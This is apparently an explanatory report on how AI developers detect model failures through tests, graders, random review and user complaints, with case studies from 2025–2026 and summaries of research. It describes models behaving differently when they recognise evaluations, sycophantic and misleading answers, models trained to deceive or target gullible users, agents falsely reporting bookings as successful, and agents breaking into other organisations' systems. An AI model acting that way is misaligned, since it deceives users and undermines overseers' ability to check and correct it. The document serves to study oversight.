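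Jones and colleagues fitted this pattern to the ten riskiest queries in each test. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, the method underestimated the highest risk in 34% of cases, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

A forecast within a factor of ten may be good enough to decide whether a problem needs attention before release, but it is too rough to show whether a fix has halved the failure rate. The method requires the developer to name the behaviour in advance. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of a specific reply directly from the model, whereas an outsider without that access would have to sample many replies to each query. They used queries written by an AI model and tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times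 as many queries as the original test. They didn't study what happens when real users ask different kinds of questions, so a forecast from last year's queries could be badly wrong if people start using the system for something new.

### Graders, blind spots and privacy

The 3 ÷ *p* rule assumes a perfect grader. Suppose an automated grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of sessions with no failure. For a common failure with *p* = 1%, a sample of 10,000 sessions produces about 90 correct flags and 10 false ones. For the failure that affects 1 in 100,000 sessions, a sample of 300,000 produces about three correct flags and 300 false ones. A person can check 303 flagged sessions far more easily than all 300,000, but the grader's raw count would overstate the failure rate about a hundredfold.

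An evaluator who knows how often the grader errs can correct the estimate:

*p* = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (share of failures caught − false-flag rate)

For the common failure, the grader flags 0.999% of sessions, and the formula gives (0.999% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%) = 1%. For the rare one, it flags 0.1009%, so even a tiny error in the estimated false-flag rate would overwhelm the result.

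A forecast can match later measurements even if the grader is wrong. Williams and colleagues used the same AI graders on the replays and on real traffic, so if the graders missed some kind of lie, they would have missed it both times. Graders may also need to see the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering, to tell a lie from an honest mistake. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the error in predicting how often models concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

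Like the shop's classifier, fixed test sets and graders with fixed instructions miss failures that nobody thought of. OpenAI, for instance, had no release test for sycophancy when it shipped the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Random review and replay are more likely to catch unexpected failures if the reviewer looks for anything odd. Williams and colleagues found that an open-ended audit of replayed conversations would have revealed the calculator trick before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. But this is one fairly common failure, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit.

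Privacy restricts which sessions anyone can review. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, use through other companies' software and, for technical reasons, conversations with file attachments. If a model often misreads attached contracts, this sample would not reveal it, however large, but a lawyer who spots the mistake could report it.

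Outside evaluators usually can't see real sessions. Sheahan and Carroll tried replaying WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. The failure rates forecast from these replays were typically within a factor of three of the real rates. The forecasts were much worse for failures that arise during tool use or longer tasks, both of which are rare in those older chats.

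### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can make a measured failure rate far too low. Suppose a model fails in 1% of real sessions but in only 0.1% of the tests it recognises, and it recognises 99% of tests. The measured failure rate will be

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 1% ≈ 0.11%

which is about nine times too low. Running more tests of the same kind would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer. The error can also go the other way, if a model behaves worse because it realises that its actions have no real consequences.

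Models are good at telling tests from real use when someone asks them to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. Needham and colleagues (2025) measured scores of up to 0.83 with a different set of transcripts.

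Some tests are far easier for a model to recognise than others. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own sessions as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of traditional tests as tests, apparently because of clues such as exam-style questions. It also labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests, often because the user was trying out the model or asking for help with school work.

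A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted or act on it. In 26.8% of cases in a group of tests for scheming, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. But counting these mentions can understate awareness, since Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5 often recognises evaluations without saying so.

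The evidence is mixed on how much models' awareness of being tested changes their behaviour. OpenAI states that such awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. In September 2025, it reported that new training had cut covert actions by its o3 model from 13% to 0.4% of tests, but warned that the model's growing ability to recognise tests might explain some of the improvement. Anthropic has found only modest effects in Claude Sonnet 5, even though that model mentions evaluations significantly more often than its predecessors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did.

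Evaluators may be unable to show that the effect is small, even if it is. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the tests. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that Apollo Research had similar doubts about its tests of GPT-6 Astra, which mentioned evaluation much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol had.

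One response is to build tests from real traffic. OpenAI researchers proposed this in December 2025 as *production evaluations* and later developed it into the replay method. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of replayed conversations and 5.38% of real ones as tests. But in this comparison, GPT-5.2 was replaying its own earlier conversations. When a developer tests a new model, an older model has written the earlier replies, which the new one might notice.

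Li and colleagues found some evidence for this concern. Conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 looked less like tests than those written by other models, whichever model judged them. The difference between developers' models persisted even after the judging model rewrote up to the last nine messages. Replaying conversations from the same developer's previous model probably reduces the problem, and Li and colleagues recommend using conversations from the same model family where possible.

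Random review and user reports avoid artificial test cues because a session is selected or reported only after it has happened. OpenAI runs an automated monitor on every external GPT-6 Astra session in which the model uses tools, although this takes significant computing power. No such session is missed through sampling, but the monitor can still make mistakes, and OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

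## Cases in which reports and tests disagreed

OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of several failures since 2025. Readers can use these accounts to compare what the companies' own checks showed with what users, staff and outsiders noticed. Most of the dates come from the companies, which have an interest in appearing to have responded quickly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

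OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o more flattering on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in most checks before launch. Results were generally good on fixed test sets covering maths, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI had also run an *A/B test*, which gives a small number of users the new model and compares their ratings, preferences and habits with those of other users. Those who tried the update seemed to like it.

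None of these checks measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who try out each new model by talking to it, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were concerned about its tone and style, but no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. OpenAI weighed these vague doubts against the good numbers and launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

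OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday 28 April, three days after completing the release. The rollback took about 24 hours.

Users supplied evidence both for and against the update, so it helps to separate their ratings from their complaints.

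| Signal | When OpenAI had it | What it suggested | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff judgement | Before launch | Something was slightly off | Launched anyway |
| Thumbs ratings and other A/B results | Before launch | Users liked the update | Treated them as a reason to launch |
| Public complaints | Within days of launch | The model flattered people and agreed with dangerous ideas | Withdrew the update |

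A thumbs rating usually records whether one person liked one reply, so someone whose business plan gets lavish praise may well click thumbs up. The public complaints described what was wrong and gave examples. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists several, including one in which ChatGPT endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication.

Averages can also hide a serious problem that affects few users. If 60% of 10,000 test users prefer the new model and 100 see something alarming, the overall result still looks good. After a full release, a few affected users can make the problem public. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even one complaint per million users would have meant 500 complaints.

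OpenAI's withdrawal of the update is weaker evidence for reports over tests than it first appears. The A/B test was an active test, because OpenAI chose who would try the model, but it relied on users to judge whether the model was good. Thumbs ratings had also helped to train the update, which made them a doubtful check on it. OpenAI doesn't say how much its decision to withdraw the update was based on public complaints rather than its own monitoring that weekend.

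OpenAI responded mainly by strengthening its checks before release. It promised to add sycophancy tests, to let staff block a launch on their own judgement even when A/B results look good, and to invite some users to try models early. It also accepted that tests would sometimes miss subtle changes that become clear in real use.

OpenAI was slower to deal with reports that ChatGPT had encouraged delusions. Georgetown Law cites a New York Times investigation that found several cases. In one, a man suspected he was living in a false reality, and ChatGPT told him to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication. OpenAI told the newspaper that it was working to understand and reduce ways ChatGPT might reinforce such behaviour. At the end of July 2025, three months after the rollback, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had still not published technical details of its fixes for sycophancy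 or had them independently checked.

One reason may be that OpenAI had no single update to withdraw. Georgetown Law notes that sycophancy was a problem before the April update and continued after the rollback. Delusions are also harder to detect than flattery, whether through reports or tests. Flattery can appear in a single reply, but a delusion may develop over a long conversation, so tests of single replies would probably miss it. The person affected may believe the chatbot, which leaves relatives or friends to notice that something is wrong.

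### Complaints about Claude in 2025

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained for several weeks before the company opened an investigation. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults in the systems that run the models.

| Fault | Began | What users might see | Anthropic's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers meant for very long inputs | 5 August | Worse replies | 4 September |
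| A wrong setting made unlikely words more probable | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, or errors in code | 2 September |
| An error in choosing the next word sometimes ruled out the likeliest one | 25–26 August | Worse replies, but inconsistently | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another |

The routing fault at first affected only 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and an ordinary benchmark could easily miss a fault that small. If a model normally answers 80% of test questions correctly, its expected score would drop only to 79.4% even if every misrouted request failed. On 1,000 randomly drawn questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 percentage points.

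Anthropic gives other reasons why its evaluations missed the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could still complete a test task after a bad step. Anthropic also hadn't been running its quality evaluations continuously on the live systems, where the routing fault occurred.

Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too, so some users could get many poor replies in a row, which made the problem easier for them to notice. About 30% of active users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message misrouted. Others saw nothing wrong, so users gave contradictory reports about whether Claude had got worse.

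Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't suggest a common cause. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made the routing fault much worse. At its peak two days later, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Complaints jumped on the day of the change, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to it.

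Privacy rules made investigation harder by limiting when engineers could look at conversations, especially ones that users hadn't submitted as feedback. A public post saying that Claude seemed worse might therefore give engineers nothing they could reproduce. Anthropic had published a notice about the faults by 9 September, about five weeks after the routing fault began. Willison (2025), a software developer, discussed the notice on his blog.

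Reports also helped Anthropic work out which models a fault affected. It first found the word-choice error in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there. It then noticed user complaints about Claude Opus 3 that matched the error, and reversed the change for that model too. Anthropic couldn't reproduce the error in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous testing on live systems and better tools for investigating feedback. It also concluded that it would still need users to tell it when Claude's replies got worse.

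### Complaints about Claude Code in 2026

Users began complaining about Claude Code again in March 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the problems varied widely depending on when people used the product and which features they relied on. Anthropic had made three separate changes, and its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes what the company's tests had shown about each.

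On 4 March, Anthropic reduced how much Claude Code reasoned by default, to make it faster. Its tests had shown that this would make results slightly worse on most tasks, but Anthropic thought the extra speed was worth it. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. Both the tests and the complaints showed a drop in quality, but test scores don't measure how much quality people will give up for speed, and users cared about the loss more than Anthropic had expected.

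On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a bug that made Claude Code keep discarding its earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for more than an hour. Users complained that it was forgetful and repeated itself. The bug had passed code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and trials by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated internal experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

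On 16 April, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, Anthropic added a line to the model's instructions telling it to keep its messages short. While investigating complaints, the company ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the instructions one at a time to see what each did. One evaluation showed that the new line reduced performance by 3%, so Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

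The timing of complaints can be misleading. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) covered the complaints in Fortune on 14 April, after Anthropic had fixed two of the problems and before it introduced the instruction to be brief. The article presumably reflected experiences from earlier weeks. A manager who used press coverage to judge the fixes might have wrongly decided that they had failed.

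Anthropic said that users who sent feedback through Claude Code or posted specific, reproducible examples had enabled it to find and fix the problems. It planned to have more staff use the exact public version, run broader tests before changing the model's instructions, and release some changes more gradually.

The continuous tests that Anthropic had promised in 2025 might not have helped much with the 2026 faults. The 2025 faults were in the systems that run the models, but the 2026 faults were in products built around the models. A test that sent questions directly to the model would have bypassed those products.

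### Unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026

In 2026, several companies discovered that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems. The companies were testing most of the agents described here, so customers weren't using them and some safeguards were off. But the organisations they broke into could have noticed and reported the intrusions, as people can report a deployed system's failures.

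| Incident | When it happened | How the agents' developer found out | When the developer knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | An internal alert, then contact with the victim | 20 July |
| An OpenAI model accessed an Australian Medicare system | 18 June | A review of earlier incidents | August |
| Anthropic models broke into three organisations | April onwards | A review of earlier test sessions | 24 July |

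Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, was the first to discover the July intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the company's automated monitoring had detected the intrusion earlier that week. The company could tell that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but didn't know which model it used.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. According to OpenAI's August technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July about unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and stopped it. On 20 July they found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the intrusion, which made it likely that both companies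 were investigating the same incident. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the intrusion to link it to its own agents.

OpenAI had received several earlier warnings:

- in late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents accessing the internet without permission;
- on 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an evaluation but advised that it didn't need to stop;
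- on 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service, which OpenAI then shut down.

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and the intrusion began four days later. At the time, the leaders in charge of incident response hadn't understood the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

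Staff had noticed the behaviour and automated monitoring had raised alerts, so both channels had worked to some extent. The main weakness was in how OpenAI handled these warnings. More reports might not have helped unless someone with the authority to stop the evaluation had connected them. OpenAI has since said it will centralise its response to incidents.

OpenAI also had an automated reviewer for its commercial products that it wasn't using on these agents. After the incident, OpenAI ran it on some of the agents' sessions and found that the reviewer would have flagged many dangerous actions. This was a test on a known incident, so it is weaker evidence of how well the reviewer would have worked at the time.

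In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board in July and about 700 had joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They focused mostly on 7–13 July, a period that OpenAI had set, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They didn't examine how OpenAI had investigated the incident, so the account of the earlier warnings rests mainly on OpenAI's own report.

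Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing its own past tests. It began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, to check for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test sessions in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic found suspicious sessions on the first day, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It told the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July.

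The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic didn't notice them for about three months. Two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed either, and Anthropic hadn't yet managed to reach the third. A separate automated security system had removed a malicious software package that one of the models had published, but this didn't alert Anthropic to what its model had done.

A small random review would probably have missed the incidents too. They involved only six of the 141,006 sessions, or about 1 in 23,500. By the 3 ÷ *p* rule, reviewers would have needed to read about 70,000 randomly chosen sessions for a 95% chance of finding an incident. Anthropic knew what to look for and searched all the relevant sessions. It concluded that monitoring sessions as they ran, or reviewing them more thoroughly, could have revealed the problem sooner, and it urged other developers to do similar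 reviews.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, on 18 June. OpenAI discovered the access in August while reviewing earlier incidents in response to the Hugging Face intrusion. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address.

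The government learned of the access twelve weeks after it happened. OpenAI took between six and eleven weeks to discover the access, depending on when in August it found out, and then waited between ten days and six weeks before telling the government. Better monitoring could have shortened only the time to discovery. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned to inform those affected sooner, even with only partial information. OpenAI is now reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

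In a smaller incident, ABC News reported on 10 August that an AI assistant acting for a gym customer had altered the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and had removed another customer from a waiting list, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026). The other customer might have seen only that their place was missing, with no way to tell that an AI system was responsible. The assistant's user was best placed to notice the failure but, as with a wrongly granted benefit, may have had the least reason to report it, because they got what they wanted.

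### Failures that neither channel catches

Published cases can't show how often reports or tests succeed. Like public incident databases, they probably leave out many faults that tests caught early, which makes testing look worse than it is. They may also make complaints look more useful than they are, because companies rarely write about complaints that led nowhere.

Collecting more cases would help identify recurring problems, but wouldn't remove this bias. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically. The 44 cases don't show how many others happened, or how often agents behaved properly.

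Suppose a system fails 1,000 times, and reports find 10% of the failures while tests independently find 30%. Both methods miss 90% × 70% = 63% of the failures, or 630, and none of those could appear in a collection of known cases.

Anthropic discovered its April incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure led it to search its old sessions. A developer that hasn't done a similar search can't conclude from a lack of complaints that its own agents have had no similar incidents.

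## How an AI system can change what gets reported about it

An update to a chatbot can change both the rate *d* at which users notice its mistakes and their willingness *q* to report them, because the chatbot writes the answers that users judge. Both also depend on people and their circumstances. For example, customers may overlook a wrong returns period because they haven't read the policy, and those who notice it may stay silent because complaining takes time.

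Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a week and fails in 10,000 of them. Users notice 20% of the failures and report 5% of those they notice, so the developer can expect

10,000 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 100 reports

An update then makes the chatbot less accurate but more fluent and confident. It fails 20,000 times a week, and users notice only 5% of the failures:

20,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 50 reports

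Reports have halved even though failures have doubled. Ordinary under-reporting would also hide most of the failures, but if *d* had stayed at 20%, reports would have doubled to 200 and the developer would have seen that something was wrong.

A developer can cause this without intending to, by training the chatbot to attract fewer complaints or by trying several updates and keeping the one with the fewest. The chatbot doesn't need any goal of avoiding complaints. The table compares three possible updates. The last column gives the expected number of failures that a perfect reviewer would find in 1,000 randomly chosen conversations.

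| Effect of the update | Failures per week | Noticing rate (*d*) | Expected reports | Failures found by random review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 10,000 | 20% | 100 | 10 |
| Half as many failures | 5,000 | 20% | 50 | 5 |
| Failures half as noticeable | 10,000 | 10% | 50 | 10 |
| Twice as many failures, a quarter as noticeable | 20,000 | 5% | 50 | 20 |

The three updates look equally good to a developer who counts complaints. Training probably produces whichever kind of change is easiest to make. If a chatbot replies in the wrong language, users will notice whatever its tone, so it can avoid complaints only by switching to the right language. If it gives advice that users can't check, sounding more convincing may be easier than giving better advice.

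Few if any studies seem to count both failures and complaints before and after such a change. Researchers have mostly measured whether people approve of AI answers, which is related to whether they would complain but isn't the same thing.

### Answers that please the user

People tend to like an answer that agrees with them, and someone who likes an answer has little reason to report it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how often language models side with users and how this affects the users. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had decided that all of these writers were in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer they were not in the wrong in 51% of cases. Some of the forum's verdicts may have been unfair, but probably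 not as many as half.

Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined that they had written one of four such posts and read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. The table compares people who got the agreeing AI with those who got the disagreeing one.

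| Measure | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the AI's response quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

Participants were about equally likely to describe the AI as objective or fair, whichever version they had used. This suggests that those who got the agreeing AI didn't notice it was biased in their favour. Unlike Prendergast's clients, they apparently didn't know about the errors that benefited them, so a reward for reporting wouldn't have helped.

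The experiments probably exaggerate the advantage of flattery, because the researchers had told the other version of GPT-4o to find fault with the user. A balanced adviser might have earned better ratings. The participants also had no opportunity to complain, and their quality ratings don't show how many complaints they would have made. The version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total, and again finds that a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair a relationship.

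Ratings from real conversations show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a Claude model to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They looked for conversations that could lead someone to believe something false, or to leave moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average when this potential was moderate or severe.

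The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief because of the conversation again gave above-average ratings. Users who had acted on Claude's advice in a way that seemed to conflict with their own values, such as by sending a message it had drafted, gave ratings well below average. Part of this difference comes from the method, because the classifier often identified these actions by the user's regret, and people who regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly. But the high ratings from users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs suggest that people can be misled without noticing.

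Such cases are rare but could still be numerous. In a separate sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025, Sharma and colleagues found signs of an adopted false belief in 0.048%. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce 48,000 cases daily. Most of the affected users still held the belief when the conversation ended, so they couldn't have reported it as a failure.

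An improvement in the AI can also change which problems appear in its feedback. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm became more common in Claude's feedback during 2025. Sharma and colleagues consider whether Claude made fewer basic mistakes, so that fewer people reported them and other problems made up a larger share of the feedback. They couldn't separate this explanation from others, such as a change in who uses Claude or in how much people confide in it.

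Whether high ratings for misleading answers make the next model worse depends on how the developer uses those ratings. Many developers train a *preference model*, which predicts which replies people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to score well with it. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited the AI to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and scored the replies with the preference model. Choosing the highest-scoring replies didn't make harmful replies much more or less common. The preference model therefore neither amplified nor corrected the bias in users' ratings.

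Using the ratings more directly may be riskier. According to DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, when OpenAI trained its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a reward based on thumbs ratings weakened the influence of other reward signals. Users complained about the update's flattery within days. Flattery can evidently become so obvious that it attracts reports instead of preventing them, though a milder version might have lasted longer.

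### Wrong answers that look right

A chatbot can also lower *d* without flattering anyone, if its wrong answers become harder to tell from right ones. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied whether a common training method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), has this effect. RLHF rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve of. The reward usually comes from a preference model.

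Wen and colleagues trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the question task, they tried two rewards, one based on people's judgements of similar answers and one based on general chat preferences. They rewarded the programming model when its programs passed two simple tests, their stand-in for how people check programs.

Human evaluators then judged whether the models' outputs were correct. Thirty-five people with experience of reading and question-answering tasks had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that they did not accept as correct.

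| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 59% | 35% |
| Questions, general chat preferences | 53% | 30% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 70% | 52% |

The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training than on the earlier ones, so they hadn't become careless. If a deployed chatbot's users noticed mistakes at these rates, the fall from 59% to 35% would cut complaints by about 41% with no change in the number of mistakes.

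Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later disputed that ordinary training caused the change. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, they reviewed the original code and reported major bugs, which they argue made the training unrealistic and unusually likely to produce answers that exploit flaws in the reward. When they corrected the bugs and repeated one of the three settings, they found no evidence for the original claim. They did not repeat the other two, so those results remain in doubt.

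The evaluators accepted more wrong answers, whatever the reason, so the 2024 experiment is still some evidence that a model can become harder to check without becoming more accurate. It is weak evidence that standard training usually has this effect. Its models were far smaller than current ones. A newer system might write more convincing mistakes, or its answers might improve so much that fewer mistakes go unnoticed overall.

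### Treating some users differently

Reports can fall even if every user notices and reports failures exactly as before. Suppose half of a chatbot's users report 20% of the failures they experience and the other half report 0.1%. If 10,000 failures are spread evenly between the two halves, the developer can expect

5,000 × 0.2 + 5,000 × 0.001 = 1,005 reports

If all 10,000 failures happen to the second half of users, who rarely complain, the developer can expect only 10 reports, even though the failure rate hasn't changed.

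*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on ratings can produce a pattern like this, at least with simulated users. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. In one set of conversations, the users talked to the chatbot as if it were a therapist. The researchers made 2% of these users gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and had them reward it for encouraging harmful wishes, such as a wish to take drugs.

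After training, the chatbot encouraged the harmful wishes of these users and gave most of the others appropriate advice. The background descriptions of the 2% implied that they were easily influenced, but the result held even when the researchers left this information out. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after training on this kind of feedback.

Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change, with the trained models scoring about the same as the original. When only 2% of users were gullible, the difference in scores disappeared. These tests didn't include the kind of user who triggered the harmful behaviour, so the model could pass them without recognising that it was being tested. A random review of real conversations would include such users. If they accounted for 2% of conversations and the chatbot misbehaved in all of those conversations,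 a reviewer would find about 20 cases in 1,000.

Two attempts to prevent the behaviour had limited success:

- Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. It did make the models look better on safety tests.
- Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in some settings the chatbot learned subtler forms of manipulation instead.

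It is much less clear how likely this is in a real product. Williams, Carroll and colleagues chose how the simulated users would behave and trained the model until its ratings stopped rising. A commercial developer would probably combine ratings with other signals. They argue that the result still matters if even a small minority of real users reward harmful answers. Repeating the experiment with real people would be expensive and ethically difficult, because some of them would receive harmful advice.

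The later study of Claude conversations couldn't determine whether Claude treated people who often complain differently from people who rarely do, because Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately. A developer could check this without exposing anyone to new risks by reviewing equally sized random samples of existing conversations from both groups. Since the two groups may ask different questions, the developer would have to compare conversations on similar subjects.

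### Agents that describe their own work

Someone who gives an AI agent a task may see only the agent's own description of the work. If that description is inaccurate, they may report a problem late or not at all.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues also simulated users who asked an assistant to book something, such as a flight. The booking tool returned an error that the users couldn't see, and they tended to give bad ratings if the assistant mentioned it. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant learned to discourage users from booking at all instead of claiming success, for example by raising doubts about the weather at the destination.

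An AI system that hides its errors can delay reports or prevent them entirely. Suppose 1,000 bookings fail each week, all for trips six weeks later. At first the assistant admits the errors, and 100 users a week complain. An update then makes it claim that every booking succeeded. Complaints about new bookings stop until the first travellers arrive at the airport six weeks later. A developer who evaluated the update after two weeks would think it had fixed the problem. By the time the first complaints arrived, about 6,000 people would have been told they had bookings that didn't exist. If the assistant instead persuaded people not to travel, they might never discover that their bookings had failed.

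There is less evidence about real agents. False accounts do occur in use: the Reddit user's agent claimed to have finished a system that was partly missing, and METR's collection of incidents includes agents that faked results. But neither source shows whether training on user feedback caused the behaviour, or how often a false account goes unnoticed.

A developer can check an agent's account against a record that the agent didn't write. If an agent falsely confirmed a flight booking, the airline's passenger list would reveal it the same day. Checking is harder when there is no independent record. If an agent says it read forty documents and found nothing relevant, someone may have to read some of them to check.

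### Systems that receive or sort complaints

Many organisations could save time by letting an AI system handle complaints, including complaints about itself. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that he has fourteen days to return a coat. He finds the shop's thirty-day policy and complains through the same chatbot, which repeats the fourteen-day limit and closes the complaint. No staff member learns of the failure, even though the customer reported it. A separate program that sorts complaints could make the same mistake, especially if it uses the same underlying model.

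This adds another step at which reports can disappear. If *t* is the share of true reports that the system passes on to staff, then

expected true reports that reach staff = *N* × *p* × *d* × *q* × *t*

If customers send forty valid complaints a month and *t* is 25%, staff see only ten. An update that lowers either *t* or *d* looks like an improvement in the chatbot.

There seems to be no evidence about the size of *t* for AI complaint systems, but an organisation can estimate it for its own system. Staff could submit 50 complaints they know are valid. If 35 reach the right team, *t* is about 70%, provided that real complaints are no harder to classify than the test ones. Someone should also read the complaints the system rejected. The shop receives so few complaints that one person could read all the rejected ones. A larger company could read a random sample, using the 3 ÷ *p* rule to help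 choose the sample size.

### When the monitored party can punish reporters

Economists have studied a more hostile version of this problem, in which the monitored party can punish whoever reports it. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019; draft 2013) models an official who may be corrupt, an employee who knows whether he is, and an authority that can intervene but cannot verify what the employee says. The official can threaten to retaliate against the employee if the authority intervenes.

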